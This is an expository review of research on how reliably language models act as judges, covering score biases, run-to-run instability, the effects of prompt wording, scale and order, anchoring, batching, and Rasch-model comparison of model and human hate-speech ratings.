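Part of the probability a model assigns to a score may be unrelated to the message. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. The models used 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92, and hardly ever went below 60. The lack of low scores could mean that the summaries were good, but that wouldn't explain why the models so rarely gave a 92. People also favour round numbers, and the models may have learned this from human writing.

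Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, found a way to estimate such preferences without any text to score. They asked five small open models for a random whole number within the range of the scale, using ten versions of the request, and averaged the probabilities. A model with no preferences would give every number the same probability. The correction then lowers the logit of each number that the model favours and raises the others:

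corrected logit = logit + λ × log(equal share ÷ probability when asked for a random number)

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers chose it using a separate set of items. In the example above, suppose the model picks 7 twice as often as each of 6, 8 and 9 when asked for a random number. With λ at 1, the correction halves the weight of 7 relative to the others. The most likely score becomes 8, and the mean rises from 7.40 to about 7.52.

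Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended to pick 1. These preferences also changed with the range of the scale and with whether the prompt described the scoring task, so a measurement made with one scale and prompt may not hold for another. When the prompt described the task, the correction raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.344 to 0.380 for the coherence of summaries, and from 0.619 to 0.715 for the similarity of sentences.

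The correction did little for helpfulness, where the correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. Four of the five models gave most responses a 3 out of 4, although 4 was the most common human score. They favoured 3 when scoring but not when asked for random numbers, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues didn't test harm or any other clearly normative quality, and it would be risky to assume that the correction works there.

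### Repeating the question

Some of the best repeat-run evidence on normative qualities comes from verdicts and ratings in words, not scores out of 10. Hosseini and colleagues ran 19 model configurations ten times at temperature 1 on questions about responsibility, fault and fairness. For the median configuration, the most common answer made up 63% to 84% of its ten answers, depending on the question. Models were most consistent on whether patients were responsible for their own behaviour (84%) and less consistent on whether they were responsible for being denied a kidney (68%). If a model gives its most common answer 68% of the time, two of its runs will give the same answer at most 56% of the time.

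Simple verdicts are more stable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum. Over three runs at temperature 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict each time in 96.1% of disputes and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when yes-or-no moral questions were repeated days or weeks apart, two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a model called Luna 85.6%.

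How consistently a model judges also depends on what it judges. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse requests, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged identical responses differently in 0.44% of pairs from a Llama model and 3.61% of pairs from a Qwen model.

Studies of how consistently models judge text quality give very different results. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, and found Krippendorff's alphas from 0.265 to 0.563. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On the same benchmark, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports alphas from 0.917 to 0.992 for 14 judges. A version of Qwen 3 had the highest alpha, so the way researchers set up the task probably matters at least as much as the model.

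An average can stay steady while the individual scores behind it change. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, a judge rescored the same responses three times for safety awareness, and for most models the scores varied very little between runs. But in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an unchanged evaluation moved the overall score by about one point and changed the outcome for 21.2% of individual prompts. A company that reports the average harm of a million messages can mostly ignore such changes because they cancel out, but they matter a good deal to someone whose post is removed because of a single score.

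### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Language models often give the same prompt different scores, even at temperature 0, where the software doesn't draw at random. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues ran seven judges twice at temperature 0 with the same rubric. The share of identical scores ranged from 64.3% to 97.7%, depending on the judge and the test set. GPT-5.4 repeated its score for 86% of summaries on a five-point scale and for 74% of chatbot answers on a ten-point scale. Longer scales leave more room for small differences, which may explain some of that gap.

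The usual explanation for differences between runs begins with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions inside the model. Some models also send each token through only some of their parts, and other people's requests can affect which parts. The logits then differ slightly from run to run, and if two are nearly tied, this can change which one is higher.

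*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists these as likely causes but does not isolate them. The study fixed the versions of four judges, set the temperature to 0 and ran each ten times on one cloud platform. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The changes were concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

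A system in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, which makes near-ties visible. Over five passes, the probabilities for most answers varied at least slightly, but the verdict changed only where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. The shift of 0.05 in the table is therefore plausible.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found the same instability in judges that choose the safer of two responses. They suggest that a changed vote may not be a fault, since it can mean that the judge rates the two about equally safe. That is reasonable if the user sees the near-tie, but a user who sees only a single 7 or 8 can't tell that the other score was almost as likely.

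### Repeatable but wrong

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, like the reading on a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kg. The most repeatable judge in *Reliability without Validity*, a version of Qwen 3, had alphas of 0.992 and 0.979 across repeat runs on two benchmarks. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing, it changed its verdict on 19% of items in the first benchmark and 37% in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable, with alphas of 0.977 and 0.978, but changed only 3.5% and 2% of its verdicts after the swap.

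Averaging many runs doesn't correct a judge's harshness or leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the researchers' choice of a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs. But temperature hardly affected each judge's rater threshold, and average scores moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000.

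## Do the wording, the scale or an earlier score change the result?

Two companies that want to score harm will rarely write the same prompt. They may use different scales, such as 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or differ in whether they describe the worst score first or last. These choices don't change how harmful a message is, so they shouldn't change its score. Researchers have tested them one at a time, mostly when scoring text quality but sometimes when scoring harm.

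### Wording

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how a prompt's wording affects judgments of harm. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of requests that a safe model should mostly refuse. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked every answer as harmful or not harmful under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific information that would help somebody do what the request describes. Six prompts called for a claim-by-claim check of each answer and six for an assessment of the whole answer. Half of each set also described the judge as a safety expert. The prompts formed four groups of three, and those within a group differed only in phrasing.

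The judge marked 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Phrasing mattered more than the deliberate differences in prompt design. Among prompts with the same design, changes in wording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. The average rate for all six models was only about 3 points higher when the judge assessed answers as a whole than when it went claim by claim, and 1.5 points lower when the prompt told the judge it was an expert.

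DeepSeek's harmful rate was 20.3% when the judge was told to "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it was told to "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The first wording gave the lower rate, although "potential harmfulness" sounds broader than "harmful content". Zhang suggests that some of the expert roles given to the judge, such as "seasoned content safety specialist", made it stricter. That can't be the whole explanation, because neither of these two prompts gives the judge a role.

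Most of the variation came from requests involving copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. On cybercrime it varied by only 3.5 points, although the average rate was nearly as high (15.0%, against 17.5% for copyright). Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so their variation alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The overall rate varied by about 12 points, averaged over the six models. Zhang's explanation is that people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. Phrasing probably has the most influence where the definition of harm doesn't settle the answer.

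The judge marked none of the answers to harassment requests as harmful under any prompt. This is weak evidence of stability, because there were only 25 such requests and no harmful verdicts to compare across prompts. The rate for chemical and biological weapons varied by 4.3 points across prompts, which is large relative to its average of 5.5%.

DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were closer together, swapped places depending on the prompt. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. It also used only one judge, which gave yes-or-no verdicts rather than scores. A phrase that makes a judge slightly stricter could change many verdicts on borderline answers but move a score out of 10 by only a fraction of a point.

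People's moral judgements also shift with the wording of a question and the order of the cases. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two acts was morally worse, and showed each pair in both orders to guard against order effects. It treats whether models shift more than people as an open question. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which a change of framing shifted responses to moral decisions by 45% in models and 5% in people.

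### The range of the scale

If a model scores toxicity consistently, a statement it rates 3 out of 5 should also get 6 out of 10 and 60 out of 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by having six models score items from six test sets on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a model could give 3.5 out of 5 as the equivalent of 7 out of 10. They then converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and calculated the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

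The table gives the results for toxicity, moral choices and open-ended chatbot answers. The first column of figures shows how well each model's scores agreed across the three scales, averaged over the models. The other columns show how well the models' average score agreed with the average score from 12 graduate students, on 25 items from each set.

| Test set | Same model, all three scales | Models and people, 0–5 | Models and people, 0–10 | Models and people, 0–100 |
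| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.949 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral choices) | 0.958 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.740 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Scores for the two normative qualities correlated much more strongly across scales than scores for text quality. The difference was greatest for the weakest model, Mistral 7B, whose scores had a correlation across scales of 0.961 on moral choices and only 0.479 on chatbot answers. This counts in favour of harm scores and is a reason not to assume that they share every failure of text-quality scores.

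The advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because an intraclass correlation rises with the spread of the items' scores. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between the models' score and the people's was larger for toxicity (13.0% of the scale) than for chatbot answers (8.5%), yet the correlation was far higher for toxicity (0.862 against 0.517). This is presumably because the toxicity items range from harmless to vile, while most chatbot answers are fairly good. The figures for agreement across scales may be inflated in the same way.

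Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale. Across all six test sets, agreement between models and people was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The human raters may have contributed to the low figure for 0–10 as much as the models did. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932). With so few raters, one or two men who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused much of the drop. On chatbot answers, agreement between models and people was highest on 0–10. The study provides stronger evidence that scores on different scales aren't interchangeable than that any one scale is best.

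The models also ran at temperature 1, so some scores would have differed between two runs on the same scale. Separating the effect of a change from this variation requires a repeat run with nothing changed.

### The direction of the scale

Kim and colleagues included such a repeat run when they tested whether it matters which end of the scale is best. They reversed the numbers in a rubric, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria alone. They then converted the reversed scores back:

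converted score = lowest score on the scale + highest score on the scale − reversed score

On a scale from 1 to 5, a reversed 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. A judge that follows the rubric should end up with the same score as before. To allow for scores that would have changed anyway, the researchers also ran the ordinary rubric twice and calculated how much extra agreement the reversal cost:

reversal deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and a reversed run

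Agreement here is the share of items that received exactly the same score in both runs. On summaries, 80.8% of Gemma 4 31B's scores and 81.9% of GPT-5.4's stayed the same after the reversal. When nothing had changed, Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores and GPT-5.4 repeated 86.2%. The reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 16.9 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. Gemma ranks sixth of the seven judges for robustness on summaries when the repeat run is taken into account, and would rank second without it.

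Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set, and stayed the same in the other. In 30 of them it fell by more than 2 points, which the researchers treat as the smallest difference that matters in practice. The largest fall was 33.3 points, for Gemma on chatbot answers scored from 1 to 10. Larger models did not always have smaller falls. On four of the five test sets, agreement fell more for the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 than for the 27-billion-parameter version.

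Most of the items tested text quality, but there are two reasons to expect that harm scores are affected. On a test set that sorts its items by ability, safety was the second most affected ability overall. Judges were also steadiest when they could check a response against a source, for example to see whether a summary's claims appear in the original article. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that an outside reference makes a judge less sensitive to the numbers in the rubric, although this doesn't explain the whole ranking. If they are right, harm scores should be more sensitive to those numbers, because a judge usually has no source to check harm against.

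A harm scale also runs in the opposite direction to most rating scales, since 10 is the worst score. If one platform scores safety from 1 to 10 and another scores harm from 1 to 10, an analyst might subtract one platform's scores from 11 to compare them with the other's. The reversal results suggest that this could introduce errors even if both platforms use the same model and criteria.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each item twice, once with the ordinary rubric and once with a reversed one, and averaging the two results. Compared with a single ordinary run, this raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though usually by 0.02 or less. But averaging any two runs tends to help. The researchers also compared their method with averaging two ordinary runs and with averaging two reversed runs, and it didn't clearly beat both in any of 20 comparisons. For Gemma on one test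 set, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs, so most of the gain came from the reversed rubric.

An average can also hide a model's complete failure to follow the scale's direction. Suppose a model gives a message a 9 for harm whether 10 or 1 means most harmful. The reversed 9 converts to 11 − 9 = 2, and the average is 5.5, which looks moderate. It would be more useful to report the two scores separately, or at least to flag items where they are far apart.

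### The order and labels of the scores

A model's scores can change when a rubric lists the possible scores in a different order or labels them differently, even if the meaning of each score stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested both changes on a five-point rubric for text quality. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of Qwen3 8B's on one test set. Replacing the numerals 1 to 5 with the Roman numerals i to v changed 16.5% of GPT-4o's scores on the same set.

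These figures have no repeat run with an unchanged prompt for comparison. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about 14% of GPT-5.4's scores for summaries changed when the prompt stayed the same, so the 16.5% for Roman numerals might be mostly ordinary instability. The 46.2% for Qwen3 8B is harder to explain that way. The changed scores weren't necessarily worse. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human ratings on that test set was 0.567 with the ordinary rubric, 0.584 with the scores in descending order and 0.595 with them in random order.

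Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether judges favour particular positions in a rubric's list of score descriptions. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. Over the ten orders, a judge that responds only to the descriptions should pick each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gives. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS 120B was close to 20% for both.

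The direction of the bias differs between models, so no single order of the rubric is fair to all of them. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, and rewriting the list as a paragraph made the bias about 20% stronger. Averaging over several orders helped the judges that had a strong bias. Three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%.

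Li, Dou and colleagues, by contrast, advise against random orders, because these often made scores less accurate. The two recommendations are compatible. If every item uses a rubric in the same random order, the judge's bias toward a position always favours the same score. Averaging the results from different orders mostly cancels out this bias.

Many prompts ask for several scores at once, and the order of the questions then affects the scores too. When Xu and colleagues varied the order of criteria such as coherence and relevance, the order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, moving one criterion within the prompt changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging several criteria in one prompt with judging them separately. The combined prompt made a small judge,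 Qwen2.5 3B, more likely to decide that a response met a criterion, and the size of the increase depended on the criterion's position. The judgments of a larger model, GPT-OSS 20B, changed much less.

These tests all used text quality, but harm prompts often ask for several ratings too. A prompt might ask for the severity of an injury, its likelihood and the number of people affected. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate speech, has models rate comments on several items, including insult, humiliation and violence. The total could differ depending on whether the prompt asks about severity first or last, so a company that changes the order should check for a shift before it compares new scores with old ones.

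### An earlier score for the same item

Some systems have a model score a draft, send it back for revision and then score the new version, often with the first score still in the prompt. The first score may cause anchoring, in which a number a rater has already seen pulls their next number towards it. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People estimated 25% after seeing the wheel stop at 10 and 45% after seeing it stop at 65.

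Kapetanovic and colleagues tested eight models for a similar effect. The models scored 20 texts, such as summaries and short pieces of fiction, from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others contained the same text but described it as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

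Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained an earlier score. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only by 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of scores that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Part of the drop may come from the word "revision" or the attempt number, because the study had no prompt that added only an earlier score.

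If this were the same effect as the wheel of fortune, an earlier score of 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. This happened for one summary, where each extra point on the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. For one piece of creative writing, however, the probability that GPT-4.1 would write a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 0.07 to nearly 1 once an earlier score appeared, and the rise was almost the same whether that score was 1 or 3.9. In that case GPT-4.1 seems to have responded more to the information that the text had failed before than to the number itself. The study used only failing scores as earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether a high one would have raised the new score.

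The wheel of fortune obviously had nothing to do with Africa, whereas the prompt presented the earlier score as a genuine assessment. An examiner who hears that a colleague failed an essay may reasonably look harder for faults, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. So a model that lowers its score after seeing an earlier one isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the second score then depends partly on the first, so it isn't an independent check.

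The researchers' second experiment came closer to a normative judgement. It used 441 business messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting towards a violation, or prohibited, and it treated those labels as the correct answers. An older classifier had got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the classifier's label and only 11.3% when it did. On the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a randomly chosen wrong label.

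This result shows that a wrong earlier verdict can lead a model to repeat the error, but it overstates the harm of showing earlier verdicts, because every label GPT-4.1 was shown was wrong. The classifier labeled about half of the messages correctly, and showing those labels might have improved GPT-4.1's accuracy on those messages. The net effect depends on how often the earlier verdict is right and whether the model gives it too much weight.

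An instruction to disregard earlier verdicts seemed to work on the 219 messages, since accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. It didn't work for numerical scores on the one summary that the researchers tested, where earlier scores lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 points with it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. If the aim is an independent score, leaving the earlier one out of the prompt is simpler than adding any of these instructions and is certain to remove its influence.

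### Other items in the same prompt

Companies often save money by putting many items in one prompt and asking for a verdict on each. When the model judges the twelfth item, it has already read all the others and written eleven verdicts. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether this affects judgements of harm in social media comments, among other tasks. The researchers divided 2,000 comments at random into batches of 25, had five small open models judge them, and then repeated this with different random batches.

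Changing the batches changed 11% to 22% of the five small models' decisions about harm and short-answer grades. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items, with the batches kept the same, changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer. For four somewhat larger models, changing the batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions. For star ratings of reviews, where the right answer is usually clear, it changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the small models' decisions.

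This would barely show up in a check of overall accuracy, because the changes largely cancel out in the average. The researchers measured how well the verdicts separated, for example, harmful from harmless comments, using a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Batching lowered that statistic by at most 0.033 compared with judging items one at a time, and in some cases raised it slightly.

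Xie and Alanwar found that both the neighbouring texts and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its decisions. Editing only the earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%. Taking a majority vote over nine different orders of the same batch still left 52% to 60% of the changes. A majority vote over 15 random batches disagreed with the model's verdict on the item alone 8.4% to 17.8% of the time, so batching shifts verdicts in a consistent direction as well as adding noise. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt.

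Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a contrast effect within batches. They had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because a good proposal, once accepted, can't come up again in the batch, so the next one is slightly more likely to be weak. At Gemini's overall acceptance rate, this alone could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points. But the contrast effect remained in all three models after Li and Ding statistically controlled for the quality of each proposal.

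Xie and Alanwar cite research that found similar effects in people, who rated items relative to the range they had seen and avoided long runs of the same decision. In a queue of comments being scored for harm, a contrast effect would give a nasty comment a lower score after a death threat than after a birthday greeting.

Whether this is a bias depends on the question. Li and Ding point out that reviewers often judge a proposal against the standard set by the rest of the batch. Comparison is necessary when a grant panel has money for only ten projects, or a moderator has time to read only five of 25 reports. But whether a comment threatens somebody doesn't depend on the comments around it. A platform that wants a ranking can reasonably put items in one prompt if the prompt includes every item it needs to rank. If it wants to compare each score with a fixed cut-off, the other items in the prompt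 can only distort the result.

### Examples with scores

Some context belongs in the prompt because it helps define the scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses anchoring on purpose. Before the judge scores four candidate answers to a question, the method adds a scored example from the same category for comparison.

Li, Dou and colleagues found that adding a model answer with its score to the prompt can change more scores than anything else they tried. On one test set, an example with the top score of 5 changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores, while reversing the order of the rubric changed 23.6%. The example also brought the scores closer to human ratings, so the number of changed scores alone can't show whether a change in the prompt improved the scores or made them worse. Examples with scores from 1 to 4 were riskier, because DeepSeek V3 and two Qwen models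 then tended to give other answers scores close to the example's. Xu and colleagues used one example from each end of the scale, which reduced the preference for particular positions in the rubric by about a third.

None of these experiments used examples of harm, and a harm scale has no direct equivalent of a perfect answer. A platform could instead fix a few reference messages, such as a rude joke at 2 and a credible death threat at 9, and check that scores don't cluster around the reference scores. It should also show the same examples with every message. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* picks a new example at random for each question, which is fair to the four answers the judge compares. A harm filter that did the same might score one message alongside a rude joke and another alongside a death threat.

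## Does a 7 mean the same from every model and at every point of the scale?

Two models can rank items equally well and still give them very different scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 essays by Brazilian students from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores all correlated similarly well with human scores, at between 0.47 and 0.56. But Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, so a 600 from Claude was a much better mark than a 600 from Llama.

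Trained human graders differ in strictness much less than models do. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's averages differed by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest of 11 models' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. That gap tends to be wider with eleven raters than with two, but the models' standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times the people's.

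Models differ in the same way when they score harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five open models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm, from 0 to 1. The models' average scores for the same answers ranged from 0.072 to 0.158, and nearly all of one model's scores were one of three values. The gaps also depended on the kind of harm. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the five-model average, while Qwen 2.5 Coder's scores for informational harm, such as factual errors, were 0.4 times the average.

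The models agree more when the harm is obvious. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six models label requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. Of the requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Gemma 3 27B labeled 13% safe and Llama 3.3 70B labeled 81% safe. Of the requests about violence, self-harm and crime, no model labeled more than about 7% safe. Gemma labeled 59% of the advice requests dual-use, so much of the disagreement was about the boundary between safe and dual-use.

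### Separating the rater from the item

Examination boards have long had to deal with strict and lenient examiners. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of an item from the strictness of whoever rated it. It predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the answer just below it:

log-odds of the higher answer = item's level − question's difficulty − rater threshold − category step

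The odds are the probability of the higher answer divided by the probability of the one below, and log-odds of 0 mean the two are equally likely. When social media comments are rated for hatefulness, the item's level is how hateful the comment is. The question's difficulty is how hateful a comment must be before people say yes, so "does it call for killing?" is more difficult than "is it disrespectful?". The rater threshold is the same for every question a rater answers. The category step is the extra hatefulness needed to move from one answer to the next, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

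Suppose a comment has a level of 2, and the statement "this comment is insulting" has a difficulty of 1. The step from "disagree" to "agree" is −1, and the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is 1. For a rater with a threshold of 0, the log-odds of "agree" over "disagree" are 2 − 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2, so "agree" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The log-odds of "strongly agree" over "agree" are 2 − 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the two are equally likely. For a second rater with a threshold of −1, both log-odds are higher by 1, at 3 and 1.

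| Answer | Rater with threshold 0 | Rater with threshold −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagree | 6% | 1% |
| Agree | 47% | 27% |
| Strongly agree | 47% | 72% |

Researchers estimate the levels, difficulties, thresholds and steps that best explain the answers. Different raters must have rated some of the same comments, because otherwise low scores could mean either mild comments or strict raters. When the method works, a comment's estimated level doesn't depend on whether a strict or a lenient rater rated it. But the equation assumes that a rater's threshold is the same on every question and for every kind of comment. If that is false, subtracting the threshold won't make two models' scores comparable.

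### Nine models rate hate speech

*Rating the Raters* tests this assumption on hate speech, a clearly normative quality. Sachdeva and Boudol used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The collection's creators had designed the questions for people and calibrated them with the Rasch model. Nine questions range from sentiment, respect and insult to dehumanisation, violence and genocide, and each has five possible answers. The tenth asks directly whether the comment is hate speech and has three.

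Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the questions for 5,990 of the comments. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the language models' answers and another to people's. The two sets of comment levels had a Spearman correlation of 0.916, so language models and people ranked the comments in much the same order. The comments may have been easier than most, because the researchers chose ones where at least 75% of the human raters agreed on which group was the target.

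To compare thresholds, Sachdeva and Boudol placed the models on the human scale, using 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged hatefulness more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at −1.27. The difference of 1.09 means that, at any step on any question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful answer were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger group of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.52.

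However, one threshold per model didn't fully explain the models' answers. The researchers added a correction for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant. All nine models were even more likely to answer yes to "is this hate speech?" than their thresholds predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they were generally less likely to answer yes than predicted. For example, 75% of people but only one of the nine models classified a comment about violence against disabled people as a call for genocide, although people and models agreed that it was violent.

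The researchers suggest that models read the extreme questions more literally and apply the label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. The genocide question asks whether a comment calls for the deliberate killing of a large number of people from the group, so a literal reading may sometimes be the better one. Either way, a company can't convert a model's scores to the human scale by adding the same amount to all of them, because the correction that suits "hate speech" would make the violence scores worse.

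### Steps in the wrong order

Each step up the answer scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", should take a more hateful comment than the step before it. On the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions, the models' steps were in no consistent order.

Suppose, for example, that the two steps in the earlier example were 1 and −1 instead of −1 and 1. A comment whose level equals the question's difficulty plus the rater threshold would get "disagree" 42% of the time, "agree" 16% and "strongly agree" 42%. With the steps in this order, "agree" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is, so the three-answer scale works more like a yes-or-no question.

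This may be reasonable for genocide, since a comment usually either calls for mass killing or doesn't. The collection's genocide question was reduced to two answers because its steps didn't work properly for human raters, and so were its questions on dehumanisation and violence. Disordered steps therefore occur with human raters as well as language models, and they are a reason to doubt that a ten-point harm scale has ten usable points.

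Agreement between models doesn't rule out the problem, because raters who all jump from one end of a scale to the other can agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha for the nine models was fairly high on violence (0.758) and dehumanisation (0.723), but only 0.547 on genocide.

### Question order and target groups

A model's threshold can also change with the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions so that genocide came first, most of the models became less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The change was significant only for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5, the four models that ranked lowest on a general capability index. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

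Thresholds also depended on which group a comment attacked. The effect was significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, so they flagged these more readily than the human scale predicted. Most had lower thresholds for comments about Jewish people and higher ones for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

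If a platform uses such a model to compare abuse of different groups, part of any difference will come from the model. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) calls this a violation of measurement invariance, the requirement that a measure relate to the quality it measures in the same way for every group. But the hate speech study took people's ratings as the standard. If people under-rate the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, a model that rates those comments correctly will appear to have too low a threshold. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* uses a test that changes only the group named in the sentence, so it doesn't need human ratings.

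### Crowding in the middle and at the top

Some raters avoid the ends of a scale, a habit psychologists call central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when models scored clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing that isn't recognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The study used 597 drawings, about 100 at each score. GPT-5 was within one point of the correct score for 92% of them, but it gave the exact score to only 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and 22% of those that deserved a 5. Most of the rest got a 1 or a 4 instead.

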